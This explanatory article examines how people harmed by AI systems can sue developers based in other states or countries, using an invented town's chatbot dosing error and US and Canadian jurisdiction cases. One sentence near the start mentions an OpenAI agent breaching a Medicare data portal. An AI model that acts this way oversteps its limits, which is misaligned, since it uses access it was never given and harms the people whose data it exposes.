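# Holding distant AI developers accountable for local harm

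## What stands between a harmed community and a distant AI developer?

Companies in a handful of countries build most of the widely used artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people almost everywhere use them. When one of these systems harms someone, the company that built it often answers to different courts, laws and governments than the victim does. Judges and legislators developed most of the law on this problem for manufacturers, banks and websites that did business across borders, and they are now applying it to chatbots.

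Suppose a company runs the clinics in Alder Creek, an invented small American town, and puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The company rents the AI model behind the chatbot from its developer, a firm in another US state. Some residents also use the developer's own phone app. Over one winter, the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common heart drug. Forty residents fall ill and two of them die. One man, dizzy from an overdose, drives into a cyclist who has never used a chatbot. The town pays for extra ambulances.

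If the firm that built the model were in another country, the illnesses, the crash and the ambulance bills would be the same, but almost every legal step after them would be harder.

The developer is the firm that built and released the model, and the deployer is the clinic company that used it in the town. Residents who typed in questions are users, and most of them will have accepted terms of service, which may specify where disputes must be resolved. The cyclist is a bystander who accepted no terms. The suits against OpenAI over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also involve such bystanders. The forum is the place where the victims sue. A regulator is a public body or official with the power to enforce particular rules. In American states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, often fills this role.

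The harmed community can be the forty patients, each with their own injury, or the town as a public body with ambulance bills to pay. It can also be the state, acting for everyone who lives there, or a whole country, as when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in Australia. These claimants have different losses and legal rights, and a court that will hear one may turn another away.

### Why the developer is usually somewhere else

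Alder Creek's situation is common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the notable AI models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the figures are a guide to the leading systems rather than a full count of AI models. AI use is far more widespread. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates from the company's own usage data that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The share was above 30% in 26 economies.

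People have long bought foreign cars and used foreign websites, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) argues that AI differs because of the place a general-purpose model occupies in the supply chain. A cloud computing service also crosses borders, but its customers can normally identify the provider, the contract and the data centre. Other firms adjust a general-purpose model and build it into products for medicine, finance or public administration, and an error in the original model can pass into all of them. The data, the computing, the training and the final use may each be in a different country.

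Tran's example is close to Alder Creek's. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical advice chatbot on one of the Llama models, which the American company Meta releases for others to download and adapt, and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but it is unsettled whether the foreign supplier of the underlying model owes the patients anything. Such a developer needs no office, staff or server in the country where the harm occurs, and may not know the chatbot exists.

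An AI developer's system can harm someone in another country with no other firm in between. Tran also describes an Australian regional mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one developer, it was uncertain which court could hear the claim and under which law. The mayor never took the claim to a conclusion, so the episode is little evidence of how a court would have answered those questions. Tran's wider prediction that such harms will become more frequent and more severe is based on the structure of the industry, not on a count of cases.

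### Four powers that share one name

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for several different powers. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, separates four of them.

Subject-matter jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a certain kind of dispute. A traffic court cannot hear a claim about a dangerous medical product, wherever the parties live. Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant, and it usually depends on some connection between the defendant, the dispute and the place. A law's territorial reach determines whether it covers conduct that took place elsewhere. A law that binds people or companies outside the territory of the body that made it is called extraterritorial. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience, for instance by seizing money or ordering a company to change what it does.

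International lawyers often count three kinds of jurisdiction, because they treat a court's power over the subject and its power over the defendant as a single power to adjudicate. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) explains that the categories are kept separate because different rules govern each. Canadian lawyers also call personal jurisdiction "territorial jurisdiction", which is easily confused with a law's territorial reach.

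The four powers help explain why two Canadian copyright cases against AI developers came out differently in November 2026. In the first, the Toronto Star and other news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI replied that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there and had done the training elsewhere, as The Canadian Press reported in *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025). Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court held that the court had power over the subject, because it can hear any kind of claim that no statute or agreement takes away from it. She held that it also had power over six of the OpenAI companies, but not over four others. OpenAI's web crawler, services to Ontario users, advertising and contracts there were enough of a connection to the province, even without an office.

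Justice Kimmel did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers copying in another country. Sookman stressed that OpenAI could still raise that point later. The Ontario Court of Appeal then dismissed OpenAI's appeal, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

Eleven days after that appeal ruling, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors who complained that Meta had copied their books to train Llama. The case failed because the copying and training had happened in the United States (Entangled Text, *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit*, 2026). So the publishers have a court with power over OpenAI, but they do not yet know whether the statute covers what OpenAI did, which is the issue that ended the authors' case. Similar suits by authors against Meta continue in British Columbia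 and Quebec, so the question is still open in Canada.

The patients of Alder Creek are better placed than the authors in this respect, because an overdose happens in the town, while a copy is made wherever the server stands. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential 1987 summary of the law, accepts that a state may, subject to further limits, regulate conduct outside its territory that has, or is intended to have, a "substantial effect" inside it. Even where Congress has this power, a statute may stop at the border, because, as Ryngaert notes, American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

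In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court distinguished a court's power to hear a case from the reach of the law being applied. Shareholders of the Australian bank had sued it in the United States for fraud, and the lower courts dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Supreme Court agreed that the case should end, but on the ground that the conduct a statute covers is a "merits question", in the words of the law firm Faegre Drinker (2010). It ruled 8–0 against the shareholders on the merits. According to SCOTUSblog's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, the court held that US securities fraud law does not apply to investment deals made outside the country, even those with effects inside it.

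A claimant can generally file the same claim in another court if the first court has no power over the defendant. But if the statute does not cover the conduct, the claimant has normally lost the claim under that statute and needs a different law, and perhaps a different court as well.

A claim can also fail because the court lacks jurisdiction over the defendant, before anyone considers what the defendant did. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada announced in *Judgment on appeal* (2025) that Ontario courts could not hear a Canadian traveller's claim against foreign companies over an injury abroad. The traveller's residence in Ontario was not enough to give its courts jurisdiction over the companies. Alder Creek's residents have the advantage of having been harmed at home.

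A community can win in court and still be unable to collect. Suppose the town's court has power over the foreign developer, applies local law and awards the patients $20 million. If the developer has no money or property in the United States and ignores the judgment, the patients must ask a court in the developer's home country to accept it, a step known as recognition. This is much easier when the developer is in another US state, because the US Constitution requires each state to honour the valid judgments of the others.

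### The stages of a claim

A lawsuit by the patients would go through five stages, and the four powers matter at different points along the way.

The patients first need a court with power over both the subject of the case and the developer. Even then, the court may decline the case if a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable, under a rule called forum non conveniens. If it keeps the case, it must decide which place's law applies, which may be the law of another state or country. A common starting point is the law of the place where the wrong or the injury occurred, which would favour Alder Creek. But Tran lists the choice of law and differing standards of compensation among the reasons cross-border AI claims are hard to settle or insure.

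The patients must then prove what the chatbot told them, that they relied on it and that the advice made them ill. To make a case against the developer, they probably also need to know how it trained and tested the model, and the developer holds those records. Public information will not help much. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as dataset size for several of their largest systems.

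Once the evidence is in, the court decides whether the developer is liable. Under a negligence rule, the patients must show that the developer was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, but they must still show that the product caused the harm. Tran argues that AI fits neither rule well, because the systems are opaque, they change with use, and several firms contribute to the final answer. In Alder Creek, the developer can blame the clinic company for giving the chatbot poor instructions, while the clinic company blames the model.

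The last obstacle is getting paid, which depends on where the developer has assets, whether it has insurance, and whether a court where it is based will cooperate.

The patients could easily fail to win payment even if they were likely to succeed at each stage. If they had an 80% chance at each of the five stages, and the stages were independent, their chance of being paid would be about 33% (0.8⁵). In practice the stages are not independent, since strong local ties that persuade a judge to hear the case also tend to favour local law. Still, the way the risks compound helps to explain why developers spend so much effort on the early stages, and why a victim might settle for much less than the injury cost.

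### Fines, prosecutions and routes without a lawsuit

The patients' suit is a civil case. Public authorities can use other proceedings, which differ in who begins them and who gets the money. The usual pattern in common-law countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, is as follows.

| | Civil suit | Regulatory action | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The victim, or a public body with a claim of its own | A regulator, under a statute that gives it the power | A prosecutor |
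| What they must show | Usually that the claim is more likely true than not | A breach of the statute, to a standard that varies | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, often including intent or recklessness |
| Where the money goes | To the claimant, as damages | Usually to the public treasury, as a fine | To the treasury, though a court may also order payment to victims |
| What else can follow | An order to stop or change a practice | An order to correct or withdraw the product | Prison, for individuals |

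Public enforcement and private lawsuits overlap in places. A state attorney general can bring a civil suit that ends in penalties for the state, and some regulators can order refunds. But a large fine against the developer could leave the forty patients with nothing, and the developer might settle generously with them without changing the chatbot.

A regulator avoids some of a private claimant's difficulties because it may be able to demand documents without first filing suit. It still needs a law that covers the developer's conduct and a way to enforce its orders. Tran also points out that governments vary widely in their ability to audit complex AI systems. Many of the countries that import AI are among the least able to do so.

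Blocking a chatbot is legally easier. The clinic company can switch it off, and a government with the necessary legal power can order internet providers or app stores in its territory to cut off the developer's service. The order applies to those local firms, so the developer doesn't have to cooperate. Blocking stops future harm but doesn't compensate anyone for past harm, and it does little about a model that people have already downloaded to their own machines.

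The remaining route is new legislation. A state could make developers strictly liable for medical advice, or require them to keep a local representative who can receive legal papers. Such laws usually apply only to later events, so they would come too late for Alder Creek's patients. A national government may also be able to override them (preemption). Still, Stanford HAI reports that American state legislatures have passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy has moved towards deregulation.

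## When can a US state's court hear a case against a developer based elsewhere?

Alder Creek's patients would want to sue in their home state, where the clinic keeps its records. A judge there would first have to decide whether the court has personal jurisdiction over a developer whose offices, staff and servers are in another state. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution sets the outer limit on that jurisdiction, because it bars a state from taking property without due process of law, and a court that orders a company to pay damages is taking its property.

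Each state also has a long-arm statute, which defines when its courts may reach defendants outside its borders. Vermont's extends as far as the Constitution allows, as the Vermont Supreme Court noted in *State v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), so a judge there applies only the constitutional test. Florida's lists particular kinds of contact, and a claimant must satisfy both the statute and the Constitution. Suing in federal court rarely changes the answer, because a federal court usually has the same reach over defendants as the courts of the state where it sits.

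### How the constitutional test works

The modern law begins with *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). The state of Washington wanted unemployment contributions from a shoe company based in Missouri, which had no office in Washington but employed about a dozen salesmen who lived and worked there. The Supreme Court allowed the suit and set a test that courts are still interpreting. Under that test, a state's courts may hear a case against an outside company that has enough "minimum contacts" with the state for the suit to be consistent with "traditional notions of fair play and substantial justice".

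Courts now distinguish two kinds of personal jurisdiction. General jurisdiction covers any claim against the company, wherever the events happened, but it exists only where the company is "essentially at home", which normally means the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters. For Meta these are Delaware and California. Most of the large American AI developers also have their headquarters in California, so general jurisdiction is of little help to a town like Alder Creek.

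A company can also consent to a court's power. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a Virginia man sued a Virginia railway in Pennsylvania over a cancer he blamed on his work in Virginia and Ohio. Pennsylvania law treats any company that registers to do business there as accepting general jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this does not violate due process. If Alder Creek were in Pennsylvania and the developer had registered there, the patients could skip the rest of the test. But few states have such a law, and Justice Alito, whose vote the majority needed, suggested that these laws might still violate the constitutional limit on state burdens on interstate trade.

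In other states, the patients need specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with the developer's own contacts with the state. They must first show purposeful availment, meaning that the developer chose to do business in the state or direct its conduct there. Contacts that are "random, isolated, or fortuitous" do not count.

Two libel cases that the Supreme Court decided on the same day in 1984 still guide courts on this question. In *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine*, a New York woman sued a national magazine in New Hampshire, where it sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month. The Court held that those regular sales were enough for the state to hear the case, although New Hampshire was a small part of the magazine's market and she did not live there. In *Calder v. Jones*, an actress in California sued two *National Enquirer* journalists who had written about her from Florida. The Court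 allowed the case because they had aimed their article at California, where both the story and the harm were centered. *Calder* is most useful against a defendant who does no regular business in the state.

*Walden v. Fiore* (2014) limited *Calder*. A police officer at an airport in Georgia seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers travelling to Nevada, who sued him there. The Court held that Nevada's courts could not hear the case, because the officer had done nothing in Nevada or directed at it, even though he knew the loss would be felt there. The claimants cannot be the only link between the defendant and the state, so an injury in Alder Creek is not enough by itself.

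The claim must also "arise out of or relate to" the developer's contacts with the state. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the drug company had sold almost 187 million pills of a blood thinner in California, for more than $900 million. People from other states who had bought the drug, taken it and fallen ill elsewhere still could not sue the company in California, because their claims were unrelated to those sales.

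*Ford v. Montana* (2021) shows that when an injury happens in the state, the defendant's business there need not have caused it. Drivers and passengers were harmed in Montana and Minnesota in cars that Ford had designed, built and first sold elsewhere. Ford argued that its business in the two states had not caused the accidents, but the Court did not require strict causation. Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states, and that was enough for the claims to relate to its business there. This reasoning should also help the cyclist in Alder Creek, who bought nothing from the developer, because the product failed in a state where the developer had built a market for it.

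As a last step, the developer can argue that hearing the suit in the state would still be unreasonable. Courts weigh the burden on the developer, the state's interest in the case, the claimant's interest in convenient relief and the efficiency of the wider court system. A developer that has deliberately done business in the state must make a compelling case, and large companies seldom can. The argument is stronger for a small foreign firm that played only an indirect part in the dispute.

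Claimants do not have to prove jurisdiction at the outset. If a developer asks the court to dismiss the case and the judge rules without a hearing on the evidence, the claimants generally need only allege facts that would support jurisdiction if true. The judge may also let them question the developer about its contacts with the state.

### When the developer is outside the United States

A foreign developer has the same protection against a state court, and the Supreme Court ruled against the injured person in its main decision on foreign manufacturers. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker had lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made by an English company. The company sold to the United States through an independent distributor in Ohio, and at most four of its machines had reached New Jersey. Six justices ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear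 the claim, but they disagreed on why. Four thought the company had to target New Jersey itself, not just the country as a whole. Justices Breyer and Alito relied more narrowly on the tiny number of sales and declined to write a new rule for an economy changed by the internet.

A foreign company is easier to sue in a state where it has many customers. The Vermont court pointed to a federal case from Virginia against a Russian who ran two websites that helped people copy music illegally. He had never visited the United States, but around 500,000 people in Virginia had used the sites, and he earned money from advertisements targeted by their location. The federal appeals court held that this was enough.

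If a foreign developer lacks enough contacts with any single state, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2) may let a federal court count its contacts with the whole country instead. The rule applies only if no state's courts could hear the case and the claim arises under federal law. Alder Creek's patients would probably sue for negligence or a defective product, which are state-law claims, so the rule could help them only if they also had a federal claim.

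The Supreme Court's decision in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) leaves room for Congress to open federal courts to claims against foreign AI developers with few ties to any one state. The Court upheld a 2019 statute that lets American victims of terrorism abroad sue two Palestinian bodies in US federal courts. It held that the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, does not impose the same minimum-contacts test that the Fourteenth imposes on the states. One purpose of the state test is to stop states from intruding on one another, a concern that does not arise when Congress authorizes suits in federal court. The justices did not say how far Congress could go, and the statute concerned violence against Americans, where the federal interest is unusually strong.

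### Services that treat every state alike

A chatbot is usually the same in all fifty states, so its developer can argue that it has aimed at none of them. The Supreme Court has never decided how its test applies to contacts made over the internet, and expressly left the question open in both *Walden* and *Ford*.

In the late 1990s many courts looked at how interactive a website was to decide whether they could hear a case, but almost every site is now interactive. Courts today broadly agree that a site's availability in a state is not enough, but they disagree about what more a claimant must show. Some used to require "differential targeting", meaning the company had treated the claimant's state differently from the others.

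The federal appeals court for the western states abandoned that requirement in April 2025, in *Briskin v. Shopify*. A California man had used his phone to buy something from an online shop. Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for such shops, allegedly put tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile. A trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel held that California's courts had no power over Shopify, but a larger panel of the appeals court reversed them. The majority reasoned that under the old rule a company could do business in every state and avoid specific jurisdiction in each one. They found it enough that Shopify had chosen its contacts with California, allegedly knowing that the customer was there.

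Judge Collins, who agreed with the result, would have gone further and allowed suits wherever an online business carries out an unlawful transaction. Judge Callahan dissented, warning that jurisdiction would follow a phone wherever its owner travelled, and that companies could avoid it only by blocking users in particular places.

In *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman objected that nobody can tell how far the decision goes. On the narrowest reading, an online seller can be sued wherever it knowingly sells, which many courts already accepted. On the broadest, any website that leaves a cookie on a Californian's computer can be sued in California. Goldman also argued that Shopify could not have avoided the outcome without changing its business, since few shops would want a payment service that excluded California.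 He thought a company would have to study every state's laws to learn where it could be sued.

These objections are serious for a small website but matter less for a large AI developer. Even the narrow reading covers a company that sells subscriptions to Californians, and such a company can withdraw from a state far more easily than a payment processor that handles transactions for other firms' shops.

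Other appeals courts have been stricter. The court that covers Texas refused in 2021 to hear a libel claim against HuffPost, a national news site. HuffPost sold advertisements aimed at Texans, but they had nothing to do with the libel. The court that covers Pennsylvania held in 2024 that a pizza chain's 85 restaurants and marketing in the state were not closely enough related to a claim that its website had secretly recorded visitors. The court that covers Utah refused to hear a claim over unwanted emails against a marketing firm that had not sent them and did not know where the recipients were.

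In all three cases the company's local business was separate from the harm. But when a chatbot gives a paying customer the wrong dose, the service the customer bought is the source of the injury, so even the strict courts might hear the patients' claim. In March 2026 the court for Texas found that a credit union had purposefully done business there because it had 500 members in the state and continuing obligations to them through its website. The figure of 500 comes from the Vermont Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed in a dispute over the same question.

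### Instagram in Vermont

Vermont sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company had designed Instagram to be addictive to teenagers and had misled the public about the app's safety. Meta answered that it had no office or employees in Vermont and had neither designed Instagram nor made the disputed statements there.

The Vermont Supreme Court held in August 2025 that the case against Meta could go ahead, comparing the company to the magazine in *Keeton*. More than 40,000 Vermonters aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between July 2020 and June 2021, and at least 29,000 used it daily. Meta made contracts with these users, collected their data and sold advertising to Vermont businesses that wanted to reach them. It had also studied teenagers' use of Instagram in each state and found that a higher share of them used it in Vermont than anywhere else. The court did not require any of this to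 be unique to Vermont.

Meta argued that its contacts with Vermont came from people who had chosen to sign up. The judges accepted that users start the relationship, but held that Meta had still chosen to seek them out and profit from them. They also rejected its argument that the lawsuit concerned neither the advertisements nor the contracts. The state was challenging the way Meta made money from young Vermonters, and after *Ford* it did not have to show that each contact had caused the harm. Each misleading statement did not have to be aimed at Vermont either, because Meta had created a market there and could expect its users to rely on what it said about safety.

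The ruling has limits. People in New Hampshire who were harmed there might not be able to sue Meta in Vermont, and a handful of users in a state might not be enough to give its courts jurisdiction. The judges cited an Illinois case in which a federal appeals court found no jurisdiction over a dating site whose only shown link to the state was 20 people who had given Illinois addresses.

In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, Meta argued that Vermont's judges had relied on a "forum-agnostic" business model. Nearly every free online service collects data and sells advertising the same way everywhere. If that is enough for jurisdiction, Meta argued, any such company can be sued in all fifty states, and specific jurisdiction becomes the same as general jurisdiction. Meta also cited *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, where enormous sales in California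 had not been enough to establish jurisdiction.

The comparison with *Bristol-Myers Squibb* is weak because the plaintiffs who lost there had taken the drug outside California, whereas Vermont's complaint is about harm to teenagers in Vermont. A company with tens of thousands of users in each state could still be sued in each state only over harm connected to that state. But Meta is right that the Vermont decision gives a national online company very little room to object to being sued where its users live.

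Other state courts have reached the same result. Meta listed Nevada's Supreme Court, which ruled against TikTok in 2025, and Iowa's, which did so in January 2026. Iowa had accused TikTok of misleading people about its app's safety. The Iowa judges accepted that the allegedly deceptive acts all took place outside the state, but they allowed the case because TikTok had cultivated the Iowa market and earned money from it through data collection and targeted advertising, and the claims about safety related to that business. Nevada's Supreme Court also ruled against Meta in April 2026, as Meta told the justices in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners*.

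Vermont replied that the courts had applied the same test to different facts and so were not divided. It also asked where a state should enforce its own consumer law if not in its own courts. Meta pointed to California, where nearly thirty states were already suing it together.

On 26 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in a "brief, unexplained order" (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed*). The Court chooses most of its cases, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to take one. They may decline because they want more lower courts to consider the question first, or because a case is at an early stage or has an awkward feature. Vermont had argued that its case was a poor one for settling the general rule because the plaintiff was a state. The refusal is not a ruling that Vermont was right. The Vermont decision remains law in Vermont,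 and judges elsewhere may follow it or not.

### How AI companies have fared

The best-known American case over harm from a chatbot did not settle whether the court had jurisdiction over the company, because the company did not dispute it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, along with its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Early in the case, only the founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them.

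Garcia had a reason to pursue the founders personally because, she alleged, Google had paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology and rehired both of them, leaving "a shell of a company". But a company's contacts with a state do not automatically count as its founders' contacts. Garcia accepted that neither Florida's long-arm statute nor the usual constitutional test gave the court jurisdiction over the two men. She argued instead that the company was their "alter ego". Under that theory, a court may treat owners and company as one if the owners controlled it completely and misused its separate legal form to cause the harm.

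In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the federal judge in Florida neither accepted nor rejected that theory. Some of Garcia's allegations could conceivably support it, so the judge gave her 90 days to gather evidence and allowed the founders to object again afterwards. Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025) reported that they did so that August. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) reported that Shazeer argued in a similar Texas case that the families had alleged nothing to connect him with the state.

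The same order in *Garcia* includes an early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. This matters because makers can be strictly liable for defective products. The judge let Garcia bring product claims over the app's design (the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the missing filter for indecent content), but not over the ideas in its conversations. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. At that point the judge was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment.

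If other courts agree, *Ford* will be easier to apply to chatbots, because it involved a product that failed in the state. The ruling applies less clearly to Alder Creek. A wrong dose is information, so the patients would have to blame a design choice, such as the lack of a check on medical answers. The ruling is also preliminary, and the one trial judge who made it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

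No appeals court will review it in that case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the Florida agreement covered the company, both founders and Google. The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The founders' objections seem never to have been finally decided.

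AI developers have had mixed results when contesting jurisdiction in copyright cases. In June 2024 a federal judge in Tennessee held that music publishers had failed to show jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent their case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The publishers had pointed out that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could give answers about Tennessee, but the judge replied that the site would have to offer interactions "specifically intended" for people there (CMU, 2024). In New York, a judge rejected the same objection from the AI search company Perplexity, which the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* had sued, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

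The Tennessee decision is the most useful for a developer, but it came before *Briskin* and *State v. Meta*. It also concerned the copying of song lyrics, not an injury to someone using the service in the state.

Newer complaints against OpenAI seem written with this test in mind. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued in a federal court in Florida. Joshi (2026) alleged that OpenAI had many active users in the state, sold subscriptions there and licensed its models to Florida companies. She and her husband lived in South Carolina, but that should not matter because the shooting was in Florida. In the state's own lawsuit, filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleged that ChatGPT has millions of users there.

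These are only allegations. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's case to a state court in September. That decision was about which court system handles claims of this kind and did not address whether Florida has power over OpenAI.

### Three developers in Alder Creek

The patients' case is strongest if they paid a monthly fee for the developer's own app. The developer then took their money, made contracts with them and delivered the answers to their phones. A paid subscription is a more direct contact than the advertising in the Instagram case, and the injury came from the product the developer sold. Users across the whole state count, not just those in the town, so a large developer would struggle to argue that its contacts with the state were isolated. A start-up with 20 free users there might succeed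 with that argument. Patients who accepted terms that send disputes to another court have a separate problem, even if the local court has jurisdiction.

The answer is less certain for patients who used only the clinic's chatbot. If the clinic company is based in the state and bought access to the model directly, the developer has a customer there and probably knows it. If the company is based elsewhere or bought access through a reseller, the developer could compare itself to the manufacturer in *Nicastro*. It could also cite a 2025 case in which a federal appeals court held that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, could not be sued in Virginia over its customers' alleged spying on a woman there. As Meta described the case, NSO had only licensed the software, and its customers had chosen the target.

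The patients have two replies. The first is that a rented model, unlike a machine that leaves the factory, usually runs on the developer's computers and produces each answer when a patient asks for it. That makes the developer look more like Shopify, which also worked behind another firm's website. But Shopify allegedly knew where the buyer was, while the developer may see only a request from the clinic's server. The second reply is that the developer sells its own app, which uses the same model, throughout the state. Under *Ford*, a claim can relate to local sales of the same product even if the injured person did not buy it there. But a judge who followed the pizza case might treat the app and the clinic's chatbot as separate businesses. The result could depend on the contract with the clinic and on what location data the developer receives, and the patients would need to get both from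 the developer.

A developer that only publishes its model's weights, the files that others can download and run themselves, would be the hardest to bring before the local court. The clinic may never pay the developer, open an account or contact it after the download, and the developer may never learn where the model is in use. Making the model available in the state is not enough, and even the *Briskin* court still required "something more" than passive publishing. A popular social network that the developer also runs in the state would probably not help the patients sue there, for the same reason that California drug sales did not help people who fell ill elsewhere.

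The outcome could change if the developer had helped the clinic adapt the model, sold it technical support or promoted the model to hospitals in the state. Each of these is a deliberate contact connected to the injury. Without one, a court that followed *Walden* would probably dismiss the claims against the developer, however serious the harm, and the patients would have to continue their case against the clinic company alone.

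## When can courts in other countries hear a case against a foreign developer?

American courts look at what a developer did in the state, so a firm that only publishes a model's weights may never have to defend a case in Alder Creek's court. In some other countries, where the harm happened can matter more. Canada's test falls between the American and European rules, and Canadian judges have applied it to an AI developer.

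### The Canadian test

In 2003 a metal frame collapsed on Morgan Van Breda while she was exercising on a resort beach in Cuba, leaving her paraplegic. She went to court in Ontario against the resort's manager, a Cayman Islands company. In *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the claim to go ahead there and set out the two-step test that Ontario courts now use for defendants from outside the province.

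The claimant must first show a recognized link between the dispute and the province. Sookman (2025) lists four for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence: the defendant lives or is based in the province, it carries on business there, it committed the tort there, or a contract connected with the dispute was made there. Courts have since accepted a fifth, property in the province that relates to the claim. Any one link creates a presumption that the court has jurisdiction. The defendant can rebut it by showing that the link is too weak to amount to a real relationship between the dispute and the province, for instance because only a minor part of the wrong happened there.

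The Supreme Court did not include harm suffered in the province among the links, because people who are hurt abroad still have pain and medical bills after they return home, and counting those would let almost anyone sue where they live.

The same court made the test stricter for cases with several defendants in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo* (2025). The Canadian traveller in that case was on holiday in Italy when his water taxi hit a wooden structure and seriously injured him. He had booked the taxi through his credit card company's travel service, which used another firm to arrange it, according to Bennett Jones' *The SCC Clarifies Approach to Jurisdiction Against Multiple Defendants*. The first judge let the family sue both the card company and the Italian firms in Ontario, but the Court of Appeal stopped the claims against the Italian firms, and the Supreme Court agreed. Claimants must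 now show a link for each defendant separately, and the family's dealings with the card company in Ontario did not give the court power over the Italian firms.

Belonging to the same corporate group is not enough to give a court jurisdiction over a foreign company, though there may be exceptions for agency, fraud or a conspiracy run by one controlling mind, according to Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025). British Columbia's appeal court also found group membership insufficient in a case against Airbnb, the law firm Blakes reports. This matters for claims against AI developers because one company in a group may train the model, another may sell it and a third may own both.

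### Ten OpenAI companies in Ontario

On 29 November 2024, the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and other news publishers sued OpenAI, Inc. and nine related companies in Ontario (Business Law Today's *Scraping the Surface* (2025) lists all ten). The publishers alleged that OpenAI had copied their articles, got around the technical measures protecting them and broken their websites' terms of use. They also claimed a share of the profits under a rule against unjust enrichment.

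In November 2025 Justice Kimmel rejected OpenAI's argument that it had no presence in Ontario, finding that three of the five links applied to at least some of the companies.

The first link was carrying on business in the province. Justice Kimmel counted the web crawler, advertising and sales, along with the companies' use of prompts from Ontario users to develop their models. The judge relied on the *Equustek* litigation, in which British Columbia's courts held that they had jurisdiction over Google although its servers, staff and offices were elsewhere. Google had gathered information in British Columbia with its own crawler and sold services to customers there.

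The second link was the alleged wrong. At this stage the publishers needed only a "good arguable case", not proof, that OpenAI had copied material unlawfully in Ontario. The judge applied this low standard to their allegations and the evidence available so far.

The third link was the terms of use, which the judge treated as arguably a contract that OpenAI had accepted by using the sites. Sookman found this reasoning weak because the judge had not considered whether OpenAI knew about the terms, or how a crawler collecting pages automatically could show that the company agreed to them.

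OpenAI failed to rebut the presumption. Six companies stayed in the case, including OpenAI, Inc. and the company that runs its operations. OpenAI GP and three companies connected with OpenAI's start-up investment fund left. The judge also refused to send the case to the United States, because OpenAI had not shown that an American court was clearly more suitable.

OpenAI appealed and lost again on 13 November 2026. By then the parties had spent almost two years arguing over where to hold the case, and the court still had not decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. In *No Surprise*, a blog post about the first ruling, Hugh Stephens had predicted that OpenAI would appeal and lose, and expected it to use the time to negotiate licences with the publishers. A delay like that would be much harder on patients with medical bills than on a national newspaper.

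The publishers evidently think the route is worth using. In October 2026, before the appeal ruling, a coalition including Canada's largest newspapers sued Anthropic in an Ontario court, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026).

### Does an online company need an office?

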